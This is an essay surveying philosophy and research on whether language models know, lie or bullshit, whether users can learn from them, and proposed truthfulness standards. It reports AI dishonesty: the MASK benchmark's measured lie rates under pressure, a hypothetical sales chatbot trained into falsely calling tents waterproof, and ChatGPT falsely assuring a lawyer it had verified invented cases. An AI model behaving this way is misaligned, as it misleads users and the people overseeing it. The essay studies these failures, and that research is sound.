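Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue. The comparison fits when the model itself replies "True" to an answer it would hardly ever produce, but it is less convincing for the probe. A person who can't think of a name recognises it on hearing it, whereas here a separate program identifies the answer. Unless the network also uses the information the probe finds, that information may be more like a person's height, which a detective can work out from a footprint.

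K can also be perfect when the probe rates every right answer as probably wrong. For the Volvo question, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being right and "Volvo" only 8%, but K was still perfect because every wrong answer scored lower. If a student said that each right answer was probably wrong, we wouldn't say she knew who made the bus, even if she thought the other answers were less likely.

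Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the list always included the correct answer, accuracy reached 32.0%. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters because the method requires so much computation. Each question was tested in only one wording. The size of the gap in today's leading models is unknown.

### Saying one thing and believing another

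A model may also give a different answer from the one it would otherwise give because the prompt encourages it to. To detect this, a test has to assume that the model believes something. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't pressured to lie, as long as it answers related questions consistently. They acknowledge the dispute over whether models really believe things, and accept that a model without beliefs couldn't lie.

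Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. It might have to continue a draft that already contains one, or stand by something false that it said earlier.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask neutrally about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. If the answers disagree, they conclude that the model has no belief about the claim.
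3. Another language model works out what each response claims. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, it counts as a lie.

The results separate honesty from accuracy. A model that wrongly says the poverty rate was 4%, with or without pressure, is inaccurate but honest. If it gives the right figure when asked neutrally but writes 4% in a press release, it is accurate but dishonest.

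Of the ten models whose figures Ren and colleagues list, xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but less honest (a correlation of −0.60).

Lying normally requires an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues wrote that intention into their scenarios but didn't test whether the models had it. A speechwriter who drafts a false sentence for a client may be doing something wrong, but the client is the one who asserts it. Some of the models' "lies" may be like the speechwriter's sentence. As a partial check on their labels, Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's responses with a prompt that took it out of its role and asked about what it had just said. Its replies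 agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. But the follow-up was close to a neutral question, so the agreement may mainly show that the model answers neutral questions consistently.

The scoring has also drawn criticism. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model didn't lie, including those in which it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* objects that a model could therefore improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent. In a separate discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the researchers said that a model that always evades should count as never lying. That is reasonable for a measure of lying, but the name "honesty score" suggests that it measures more than whether a model lies.

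Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top score is 96.28%. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.33% in its reasoning mode, and GPT-4o scores about 60%. These scores include evasive responses and missing beliefs, which make up roughly 25 to 35% of all examples, depending on the model. If that range also applies to the top model, it gave openly truthful answers in only about 61 to 71% of the examples.

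The link between size and dishonesty may also be weakening. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* applied the test to seven newer models. Most fitted the old trend, but two were far more honest than it predicted and also among the most accurate. The post gives no figures yet. It also notes that the prompts are meant to provoke lies, so the results don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use.

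### Answering what nobody can know

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, August 2026) used questions that nobody could answer reliably, such as whether the price of Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. Each model could give a client its best estimate as a probability, search the web, or tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal calls the first choice "commitment", but the term only means answering, not taking responsibility for the answer.

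Asked the bare question, 12 leading models answered 6.5% of the time. When the prompt also included a professional-looking panel of market indicators, they answered 54.0% of the time. In a further experiment on 24 other cases, Aggarwal replaced the figures in the panel with figures from a different date:

| What the model saw | How often it answered |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real figures | 37.6% |
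| Full panel, six indicators fabricated | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure fabricated | 36.8% |

Aggarwal describes the baseline as having no panel, though the method section lists a short one with the price and a few other figures. Either way, fabricated figures raised the models' answer rate about as much as real ones did.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Three Claude models account for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, answered 4.2% of the time at baseline, 62.5% with the real panel and 70.8% with the six fabricated indicators. Three other models nearly always answered in every condition. Another four never answered, although most of the responses from one of them were unreadable.

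The answers were also less bold than "commitment" suggests. With the full panel, the average estimate was about 8 percentage points from 50%. If Aggarwal had counted only estimates at least 15 points from 50%, the figure of 54.0% would have been 7.5%. Telling a client that Bitcoin has a 54% chance of rising is not very different from saying that nobody knows. Still, the models would have done better by saying 50% every time, which would have given an average squared error of 0.250 instead of 0.281.

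The models answered questions about what the panels showed almost perfectly, so they weren't simply confused by the panels. They could also tell that the original questions were unanswerable. When Aggarwal instructed them to classify each question before deciding what to do, they called it unknowable 90% of the time, even with the full panel. They then answered fewer than 1% of the questions they had called unknowable. Overall, the instruction reduced answering from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%.

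Aggarwal concludes that the models have the judgement but don't use it when they act. Going by the figures, it seems slightly more accurate to say that they often don't make the judgement without a reminder, since a model almost always acted accordingly once it had written down that a question was unknowable. Similarly, plenty of people would agree, if asked, that nobody can predict next month's Bitcoin price, but would still offer a friend a tip after looking at a chart. So a test that asks a model whether a question is answerable measures a real ability, but it doesn't predict what the model will do when nobody asks.

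Broersen argues that this kind of disconnect is general. In his view, the knowledge that chatbots display in their answers doesn't guide their own conversational behaviour, and more training of the same sort won't change that. Aggarwal's results support the first claim better than the second, since one paragraph of instructions was enough to connect the knowledge to the behaviour. Broersen could reply that the person who wrote the paragraph made that connection.

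Aggarwal finds a small model he trained harder to explain. After training on 540 invented examples, mostly about things like dice, coins and jars, the model declined all of the original market questions without having to classify them first. But it did so reliably only when the reply format let it reason before choosing.

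## Can a reader gain knowledge from a source that may have none?

Someone who asks an assistant where the Koraku-en Garden is and believes the answer "Okayama" has a true belief. That belief may also be knowledge even if the model has none, because people learn things from thermometers and footprints, which have no knowledge.

### Why people need a concept of knowledge

Most theories of knowledge start with a person's belief and specify what would make it knowledge. Craig (1990), in *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, asked instead why people have a concept of knowledge when they already have the concept of true belief. As Fricker presents it, his answer starts with an imaginary society of people who need true beliefs to survive. Nobody can find out everything alone, so they need some way to pick out the right people to ask. Someone who wants to know whether a predator is coming, for example,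 could ask a companion up a tree.

Craig calls such a companion a good informant, and a good informant meets three conditions:

1. The informant is likely to be right about the question.
2. The informant is willing to give an honest answer.
3. The person asking can tell that this is so, for example by seeing that the companion is up a tree.

In Craig's account, our concept of a knower developed from this idea. We gradually dropped the conditions about willingness and recognition, so we now say a spy knows a secret even if the spy will never reveal it and nobody suspects. But a person with a question still needs a source that is right, willing to answer, and recognizable as right. An assistant that is right about gardens doesn't help a user who can't tell when it is right.

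We can learn from sources that are not informants. Fricker imagines a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, which shows that the afternoon was sunny. The friend is then only a source of information, like a barometer. The same is true if you are upstairs and overhear him muttering in the hallway that he forgot the sun cream. You can learn about the weather from his words even though he wasn't telling you anything.

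The philosopher Annette Baier gives another example. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he slept in one morning, they might be late, but he would not have wronged them. Fricker adds a neighbour who stops Kant and asks him the time. If he reads it off a watch he knows is unreliable and doesn't warn her, he lets her down, because by answering he accepted responsibility for what she would believe.

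If nobody accepts responsibility for an assistant's reply, the user is in the position of the neighbours who watched Kant go by and could still learn the time from him. The exchange only looks like the conversation with Kant because the user asks a question and gets a reply.

### Taking someone's word for it

Supporters of the assurance view think that being told something gives the hearer a special reason to believe it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that speakers take responsibility for the truth of what they tell us, and that this gives us a reason of a different kind from ordinary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the difference with a fingerprint in an ice cream shop. The print is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it, but a person can only assure you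 of something intentionally.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that assurance makes no difference to how well supported a belief is. In her example, Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair, and Earl eavesdrops. Kate and Earl know the same things about Ben and are equally good at judging what they hear. Only Kate has received an assurance, yet it is hard to see why her belief should be better supported than Earl's.

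Fricker accepts that Kate and Earl may have equally strong grounds, but argues that Kate has a different kind of reason. Kate can leave it to Ben to answer for what she now believes, whereas Earl has to weigh what he hears as evidence, like the gallery visitor who listens to another group's guide.

On this view, if no one stands behind an assistant's output, its user can at best be in Earl's position. Given Fricker's concession, the user's grounds need not be weaker for that. But Ben has a reason to be careful because Kate can blame him, and Earl benefits from that care even though Ben doesn't owe it to him. The user may lack this advantage. If the assistant owes nothing to anyone, the user needs some other reason to think its answers are accurate, such as the developer's wish to keep its customers.

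The assurance view also seems too demanding to explain all learning from words. Edward Hinchman, another of its supporters, defines telling so that the hearer must recognise what the speaker intends them to recognise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics point out that most children can't understand intentions this complex until they are five or six. Younger children still learn a great deal from what their parents say.

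### The creationist teacher

Some philosophers think testimony can only pass on knowledge that the speaker already has. They compare testimony to memory, since you can't remember what you never knew. If they are right and language models know nothing, no user can gain knowledge from a model by testimony.

Lackey's best-known counterexample is a teacher called Stella, a creationist who has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. She tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. Stella doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it, but Lackey argues that the children now know it. In Lackey's view, the speaker's words need to be reliable, but the speaker doesn't need to have the knowledge.

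Stella resembles a model that has no beliefs and reliably repeats what well-informed people wrote. A defender of the memory comparison could reply that the people who wrote her textbooks knew about evolution, and that their knowledge merely passed through Stella to the children. The same reply would work for the answer "Okayama", which many people knew before the model produced it. It wouldn't work for the answer that the pine is older than the tea house, because nobody had ever compared the two dates.

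In another of Lackey's cases, Persia's eye doctor tells her that some drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores him for no good reason, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred about it. She didn't know that there was a badger, because the doctor's warning meant she wasn't justified in believing her eyes. Fred has never heard about the drops and has good reason to trust her, and Lackey thinks that he does come to know. If so, a person can learn something from testimony even though nobody earlier in the chain knew it. What Persia told Fred still depended on the badger, and a model's answer about the pine would similarly have to depend on the two dates and not on a lucky guess.

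Lackey's view is therefore encouraging for users, with two qualifications. She doesn't count machines as testifiers, so other people are the ones extending her view to language models. She also thinks reliable words are not quite enough, because the hearer needs some reason of their own to rely on them. In one of her examples, you see aliens drop a notebook written in what appears to be English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no evidence against this, but you also have no idea whether the aliens are honest, whether they use "tiger" as we do, or whether the notebook is a novel. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe what you read.

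Stella's pupils are better placed than the reader of the notebook because they have some experience of teachers and school. A person who has used an assistant for a year also has relevant experience, such as restaurants that turned out to exist and train times that turned out to be wrong. But it is hard to know which future answers that experience supports.

### Neither a witness nor a gauge

Philosophers usually treat learning from instruments and learning from testimony as different, and Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that beliefs gained from chatbots fit neither category. With an instrument such as a fuel gauge, the petrol in the tank causes the needle's position, and the driver reads the needle to learn how much is left. Theories of learning from instruments cover this mechanism and the driver's ability to read it. A chatbot produces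 sentences, and Freiman wants a theory that lets us examine their content, including whether they are sexist or spread misinformation.

Theories of testimony examine sentences, but Freiman thinks they assume that the speaker has intentions, can bear responsibility and can be an object of trust, and he doesn't want to attribute any of these to a machine. He also rejects the suggestion that an output is the group testimony of everyone who wrote the training text. Those people didn't intend to tell the user anything, and naming them as the speakers would hide the responsibility of the engineers and companies who built the system. He therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs people form from ordinary language produced by a non-human source.

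The new category describes the situation correctly but doesn't help anyone decide what to believe. Iizuka (2024) makes this objection in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, noting that Freiman hasn't said when a technology-based belief is justified. Iizuka thinks the more useful distinction is in what the recipient does with the output.

Suppose you keep your clock ten minutes fast so that you won't be late. When it shows 1:55, you correctly conclude that it is 1:45. The clock never shows the correct time, but you can learn the time from it because you know how far off it is. You couldn't do this with a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. Iizuka concludes that an instrument must respond to the world in a stable way that the user understands, but its readings don't have to be true.

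People sometimes treat human speech like this too. In a famous and possibly untrue story, a shoeshine boy told the investor Joseph Kennedy shortly before the crash of 1929 that there was money to be made in stocks. Kennedy decided that if even shoeshine boys were giving tips, prices would soon fall, so he sold his shares. He learned something from the tip without accepting it as true.

Iizuka recommends the same approach to some of what chatbots produce. In philosophy, a "defeater" is a reason that undermines a belief, and "defeat" in this sense has a standard Japanese translation. ChatGPT often used a word for losing, or for losing a lawsuit, instead. A translator who has noticed this can correct it each time. A chatbot's millions of users can test it by asking the same question in twenty slightly different ways, which would be rude to do to a person, and they can tell one another what they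 find.

Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, says a reader can also learn from an answer what a lot of people say about the topic. If an assistant dates the tea house to 1947 because thirty websites copied a mistaken leaflet, the date is wrong, but a user can still correctly infer that most websites give it. Hill adds that this inference is less reliable if developers have restricted or adjusted the model's output, as they now routinely do in post-training.

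Iizuka's approach is sensible where the errors have a pattern, but many don't. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, no rule would have let a user work out the right date from them, just as with the unstable clock. Even if a user learns a chatbot's habits, the developer may change them in the next update.

### Nobody to cross-examine

The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, by TsviBT, is about people who publish a model's text as if someone had written it. TsviBT rejects the idea that only the words matter. Two people might publish identical texts after thinking in different ways, and readers would have reason to treat the texts differently. Readers want to ask what a writer meant, what else the writer considered, and how sure the writer is. They also want to know how often the writer has been right about the subject before.

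Readers also sometimes need to trace a claim to its origin. In the essay's example, David thinks people should shun Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one source. The essay describes a sentence from a model as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and readers usually can't trace a claim in a model's text this way.

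This goes too far in some respects. An assistant will answer follow-up questions, and one that searches the web can link to the pages it used, which lets the reader trace a claim to a person. But the follow-up answer may be no better than the first. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) recounts a 2023 case in which two lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT had replied that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases, though it had no access to any.

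A comment on the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* raises the best objection to it by comparing two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that readers can easily confirm is a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If a model turned out to have produced both posts, the number would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless, even if nobody could have told from reading them that a model wrote them.

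The commenter is right that the author matters more for some texts than for others, and the comparison suggests why. Readers can check the number without knowing its source, but they can't check what a veteran saw. TsviBT could accept this and reply that most of what people tell each other is hard to check, as the essay says. "Okayama" is easy to check on a map. The designer of the garden is harder to check, and when a gardener planted a particular pine may be impossible to check if she has died and left only one newsletter. When an answer is hard to check and has no author to trust, a reader can still ask how often answers like it are right.

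### Nine hundred right answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It marks 150 of its answers as unsure, and 70 of those are wrong. These figures are invented, but they show what such marks can do for a reader:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as unsure | 80 | 70 | 150 | 53.3% |
| Not marked | 820 | 30 | 850 | 96.5% |
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90.0% |

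A reader who believes every answer will be right 90% of the time. One who believes only the unmarked answers will be right 96.5% of the time, but will have to look up the other 150, 80 of which are right. The marks help because they fall on 70% of the wrong answers but only about 9% of the right ones. If the model had marked 150 answers at random, about 15 would have been wrong, leaving 85 mistakes among the other 850, and a reader who believed only the unmarked answers would still be right just 90% of the time.

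Readers can also do some of the filtering themselves. Iizuka gives a simple formula for this. Let a be the probability that an answer is true, and b the probability that the reader judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The share of true answers among those the reader believes is then:

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a source is right only 60% of the time and the reader judges its statements correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the statements the reader accepts will be true (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04)). So a careful reader can get mostly true beliefs from a poor source. But if the reader judges correctly only half the time, filtering achieves nothing, because the accepted statements are true only as often as the source is right. Iizuka says that nobody yet knows how well people judge chatbots. They may judge chatbots less well than they judge other people,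 because a user who unconsciously treats a chatbot as a person will look for the wrong signs.

To use the table, a reader needs to know that the model marks a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. The reader also needs to know that the figures hold for the question at hand. A single answer isn't enough to establish either. Magnus doubts that any single accuracy figure could be very useful, because accuracy differs between chatbots, changes when a company adjusts its system, and depends on the topic and the wording of the question.

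The invented figures illustrate his point about topics. Suppose that 260 of the 850 unmarked answers are about little-known gardens, and that these include 28 of the 30 unmarked mistakes. Then unmarked answers about little-known gardens are right only 89.2% of the time, while the rest are right 99.7% of the time. A reader who asks about a little-known garden and relies on the 96.5% figure for all unmarked answers underestimates the risk of a mistake by a factor of about three. Separate figures for each topic would help, and testers can produce them, though they would have to repeat the work for each new model.

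### Mistakes that look like everything else

Even with the right figures, 30 mistakes remain among the unmarked answers, and they may look just like the 820 right ones. Magnus examines the ordinary ways people decide whether to believe what they read, and finds that chatbots cause trouble for all of them. Style is the clearest case. Someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so an expert style has been a fair sign that a writer knows the subject. A language model can produce that style whether or not its claims are right. In Craig's terms, fluency was one of the features people used to recognise a good informant, and they can no longer rely on it with chatbots.

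People also test a source on what they already know. If a guidebook is right about your own town, you may trust it about the next one, since it would be a coincidence if its author's knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. Magnus tried this on ChatGPT in 2023. It could give a good account of inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science. He then asked about the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name that only a handful of papers use, and it produced several paragraphs that were often badly wrong. One version credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone can tell is wrong from the name. Readers could easily have believed a version that credited it to a James, a Rudner and a Douglas. When Magnus asked about the thesis without first mentioning inductive risk, ChatGPT replied that it had no information about it.

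Today's leading models make fewer mistakes of this sort, and many can look things up, so a larger share of their answers is right. For many purposes, that is all a reader needs. If only 3 of the 850 unmarked answers were wrong, a reader who believed them all would be right 99.6% of the time, which is probably better than relying on most friends. But the remaining mistakes would be no easier to spot. Someone relying on a single answer, such as the dose of a medicine, can't tell from the text whether it is one of the three.

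The remaining option is to compare sources. Asking the same chatbot several times can expose an error, since three different birthdays for the same man are a clear warning, so Magnus is slightly too pessimistic in thinking this little better than asking once. But repetition doesn't expose an answer that is consistently wrong, and for that the reader has to look elsewhere. Magnus asks why anyone who is going to consult a traditional source anyway should bother with the chatbot. One reason is that checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. A visitor who has been told that a garden is in Okayama can look there first, instead of searching a map of the whole of Japan for its name. If the garden is there, the visitor knows where it is on the authority of the people who made the map.

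## Does the truth-telling standard apply to model outputs?

A visitor who checks the garden's location on a map is safe even if the assistant was wrong, but that doesn't settle whether a wrong answer is a failure the user can complain about. The truth-telling standard requires claims to be true, well grounded, sincere and answered for by someone. A guidebook that wrongly places the Koraku-en Garden in Kyoto fails to meet this standard, but a novel that does the same hasn't failed at anything. An assistant's answer reads like the guidebook, but perhaps nobody is claiming that its contents are true.

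### Is a chat a kind of fiction?

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that conversing with a chatbot is a game of make-believe. He starts from the idea that a language model is a model of something, as a city map is, and asks what it represents. In his view, norms of appropriate use determine the answer. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, whatever they intend, because its makers and users have established that it represents Lisbon.

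Suppose a language model continues "Venus is a" with "planet". The output might stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. Ruyant thinks it stands for the word, and gives three reasons:

- Many tokens are fragments. Some models cut "undesired" into "und-es-ired", and nothing in the world corresponds to "und".
- Developers train the networks on texts and not on measurements of planets.
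- Developers themselves call the products language models.

He concludes that a language model represents the class of texts its makers consider appropriate. A user who chats with one is imagining a conversation and using the model to work out how it would go. On this view, a false answer is not a defect, because nobody designed the system to be accurate about the world.

These reasons are weak. The letters of a printed sentence don't correspond to parts of the world either, yet the sentence can be about Venus. A cartographer may draw a map entirely from surveyors' notebooks, and it is still a map of the land. As for the name, developers also advertise assistants as a way to get answers, and they fine-tune networks for correctness. Ruyant regards such marketing as an invitation to misuse. But he accepts that entrenched practice can establish what a model is for, and people now routinely use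 assistants to find out facts.

The comparison with novels has a further problem. We exempt novelists from the truth-telling standard because they and their readers both understand that the story isn't presented as true. There is no such understanding when a parent asks an assistant about a child's fever. The exemption does make sense when a user requests a story or tells the assistant to play a lost tourist.

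Ruyant limits the exemption himself. Engineers first imagine a bridge with the help of a model, and then somebody builds it. In the same way, an imagined text becomes "actual" when a person uses it as an email, a student essay or a news article, and that person is then responsible for it. Bentley DeVilling similarly took sole responsibility for *The Polite Liar*, while disclosing that he had used GPT-5 and Claude 3 Opus to polish the language and comment on the structure. So even on Ruyant's view, we can hold an output to the truth-telling standard once someone publishes it as non-fiction.

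Ruyant would say that a user who publishes nothing and simply believes the answer is misusing the model, though he blames the companies for encouraging it. He suggests that a medical chatbot should present itself as a fictional human doctor instead of an "AI doctor". Patients might feel deluded and refuse to use it, and he thinks they would be right, because the "AI doctor" is just as fictional but harder to recognize as fiction. This is sensible advice about labels, but it doesn't help a patient who has already relied on an answer and wants to know whether anyone did anything wrong.

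### Lying and bullshit

On the usual definition, you lie when you state something you believe to be false and intend your hearer to believe it, so a model can lie only if it has beliefs and intentions. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that current AI systems can neither lie nor con anyone, because their architecture and data fully determine their output. But one could equally hold that people's brains and past experience determine what they say, and people do lie. The MASK benchmark labelled many model answers as lies, but it is still unclear whether those models intended to mislead anyone.

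The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which seems to require less than lying. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter, such as a student bluffing about a book he hasn't read, doesn't care whether what he says is true. Wyatt's *Output first* sets out their distinction between "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, and "soft" bullshit, which isn't.

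Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it has no intention to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they think its design gives it the aim of sounding convincing rather than being accurate.

Wyatt takes up several objections from David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan. A human bullshitter can care about the truth but doesn't, whereas it is disputed whether a model can care about anything. This sort of indifference is an attitude. A bored student may be indifferent to a lecture in a way that the chairs in the lecture hall are not. Calling a model's output bullshit was meant to avoid treating the model as a mind, but it attributes a mental attitude to the model.

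Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that by "indifference" they mean only a lack of concern. They add that ChatGPT differs from a rock or a book because it produces new text that looks like somebody's claims. But Popper's imaginary computer, which prints logarithm tables, also produces new figures that look like claims, and it has no concern for truth. If its tables are bullshit even when every figure is right, calling them bullshit doesn't help someone decide whether to use them.

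The charge also applies to every output equally, as Wyatt shows with two examples. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a philosophical topic, and none of them exist. In the other, he asks Claude to review a draft of his as a strict journal referee would, and it finds real flaws he had missed. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would have to call both outputs bullshit, although hardly anyone would naturally describe the second that way.

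Wyatt therefore proposes to judge the output itself. He builds on Florian Cova, who describes a tourist in a fancy French restaurant. The waiter tells him that he has picked the "Prince of the Seas", in a sauce with an equally grand name, and later brings him sardines in oil. The name isn't exactly false, and a trained diner could guess what it refers to. Cova calls it bullshit because it seems to contribute something interesting but on a closer look contributes much less. In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it fails to further any of the inquiry's aims.

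He defines bullshitting similarly, as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. By this definition, DeepSeek-V3 was bullshitting when it guessed Adam Kalai's birthday, but it isn't necessarily bullshitting when it names European capitals.

This is more useful to a reader than a verdict on all outputs at once, but it has drawbacks. Wyatt's definition still begins with an assertion that someone offers, so it doesn't avoid the dispute over whether models assert anything. He could easily replace "assertion" with "output". A harder problem is that the definition treats honest mistakes and bluffing alike. The guidebook writer who copied the tea house's hours from an outdated sign took reasonable care, but the entry would count as bullshit because it doesn't help anyone plan a visit. If another writer guessed the hours and was right, that entry would not count. Wyatt lists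 poor grounding in evidence as a feature that makes bullshit more likely, but his final test is whether the output helps.

### Confidence that matches the evidence

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling tries to state the demand for good grounds without assuming any states of mind. Like Hicks and his co-authors, he borrows Frankfurt's idea of bullshit. He argues that post-training teaches networks to sound sure because human raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones. He proposes that the confidence of an output's wording should match the evidence the system has.

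A well-calibrated model can still mislead users about its confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated on these questions. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", users see no sign of doubt, and those who trust the wording will be wrong 15 times. DeVilling compares this to a doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and tells the patient, "You definitely have X." Even if the doctor is right about 60% of such patients, he or she has misled all of them about how certain the diagnosis is.

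He expresses the proposal as a ratio:

Φ = (expected confidence of the wording) / (expected support from the evidence)

A value near 1 means that the two match. A much higher value means that the output is overconfident, and a much lower one that it is too timid. Suppose we score both quantities from 0 to 1, and give a flat statement 0.95 for confidence when the evidence supports it only to 0.60. Then Φ is about 1.6. If the model adds "probably" and this lowers the confidence score to 0.60, Φ falls to 1. (These scores are invented.)

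DeVilling acknowledges that nobody can yet measure the ratio's denominator properly. One option is to check how far an answer agrees with a collection of trusted documents, but the result is only as good as the collection. If thirty websites copied the wrong date for the tea house from one leaflet, that date would appear to be strongly supported. Another option is to count citations, but this would reward long-winded answers.

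It is also unclear what evidence a system "has" when it answers from its weights, because the weights contain no list of sources to inspect. The proposal works best where we know what the system had access to. DeVilling reports asking a model for the time in Tokyo. It answered 3:47 PM, and didn't acknowledge that it had no access to the current time until he pointed this out. An answer like this is at fault even if it happens to be correct.

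A low-quality system could do well on this test. If a model had hardly any evidence about anything and hedged every answer accordingly, Φ would stay close to 1 and users would learn nothing. The ratio measures how well the confidence expressed in an output matches the evidence behind it, so we would still need a separate standard for the quality of that evidence.

### Truthfulness instead of honesty

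In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard of truthfulness for AI systems. They distinguished truthfulness, which is whether a system's statements are true, from honesty, which is whether they match what the system believes. They thought honesty was not enough, because a system with false beliefs can be honest and still mislead people. Honesty is also hard to check unless we can find out what a system believes. Truthfulness avoids both problems because it is judged by comparing statements with the facts, which we can do even if the system believes nothing.

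Evans and colleagues put "lies" in quotation marks when they wrote about AI, and used the word for falsehoods that are "actively selected for". Suppose a camping shop's chatbot is rewarded in training for each sale, and customers buy more tents when it says the tents are waterproof. Training will then make the chatbot say this more often, even if the tents leak. Nobody has decided to deceive the customers, and the chatbot may have no beliefs about tents, but training selects the falsehood because it increases sales.

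The standard they proposed is broader and prohibits "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Similarly, a court decides whether a driver was negligent by comparing the driving with what a careful driver would have done, and doesn't need to establish what the driver believed. The standard can also become stricter as AI systems improve, because they will be able to recognise more of their mistakes.

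A ban on false statements doesn't cover everything that misleads people. If the chatbot tells a customer that nobody has ever reported a leak in a certain tent, this may be true only because the tent went on sale yesterday. A rule against deception would cover this case more easily, but applying it may again require us to ask about intentions.

The main worry about a truthfulness standard is who would decide what is true. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. In a forum discussion of the paper, one participant suggested having many evaluators, covering the whole spectrum of human beliefs, so that people could see where each AI system falls. Someone replied that this might split the internet into several censorship and propaganda regimes, which would be better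 than one but worse than none. Others suggested letting people choose whether to use a standard and whose to use, or said that regulators should restrict systems designed to persuade instead of judging truth.

Letting people choose their evaluator reduces the danger if one is captured, but many people would presumably choose one that shares their opinions. This is a serious problem for political questions. It matters much less for the location of a garden or the side effects of a common medicine, because evaluators with very different politics would agree about those. A standard limited to well-established facts would therefore be safer, though someone would still have to decide which facts qualify.

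### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue that the companies that provide the models should be responsible for the truthfulness of the output. They call models "incidental truth tellers", which are often right because reliable information is common in the training text. They worry less about obvious inventions than about "careless speech", their term for confident answers with small errors, missing context or a one-sided view.

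By their definition, careless speech is a response to a factual prompt that is presented as authoritative or factually correct and has at least one of these defects:

- It contains false or invented facts.
- It relies on sources from a single viewpoint where others exist.
- It leaves out context that readers need.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty.
- It gives no references.
- Its references are not based on the texts they point to.
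- It summarises its sources inaccurately.

Wachter and colleagues don't simply call this bullshit, because Frankfurt's bullshitter is entirely unconcerned with truth. That description might fit a network without post-training, but developers adjust their networks partly to make them more accurate. Some concern for truth therefore enters from outside, though not enough. Rehak would object that a machine can't be careless either, since carelessness also requires a mind. But a company can be careless, and Rehak thinks complaints about false outputs should go to the companies.

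Much of the harm that concerns Wachter and colleagues is cumulative. People repeat a model's small errors, websites publish them, and developers train later models on the results. Existing law deals better with harm to a particular person, such as defamation. It is hard to sue anyone over a gradual decline in the public's understanding of a subject. Wachter and colleagues searched European law for duties to tell the truth and found few, mostly limited to certain professions, sectors and state institutions. The most promising precedent they found was a decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice holding Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, even though software had produced the words.

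Wachter and her colleagues propose a legal duty for providers to reduce careless speech and to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. In the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), she says that current incentives favour limiting liability and making a profit "rather than making the technology more truthful".

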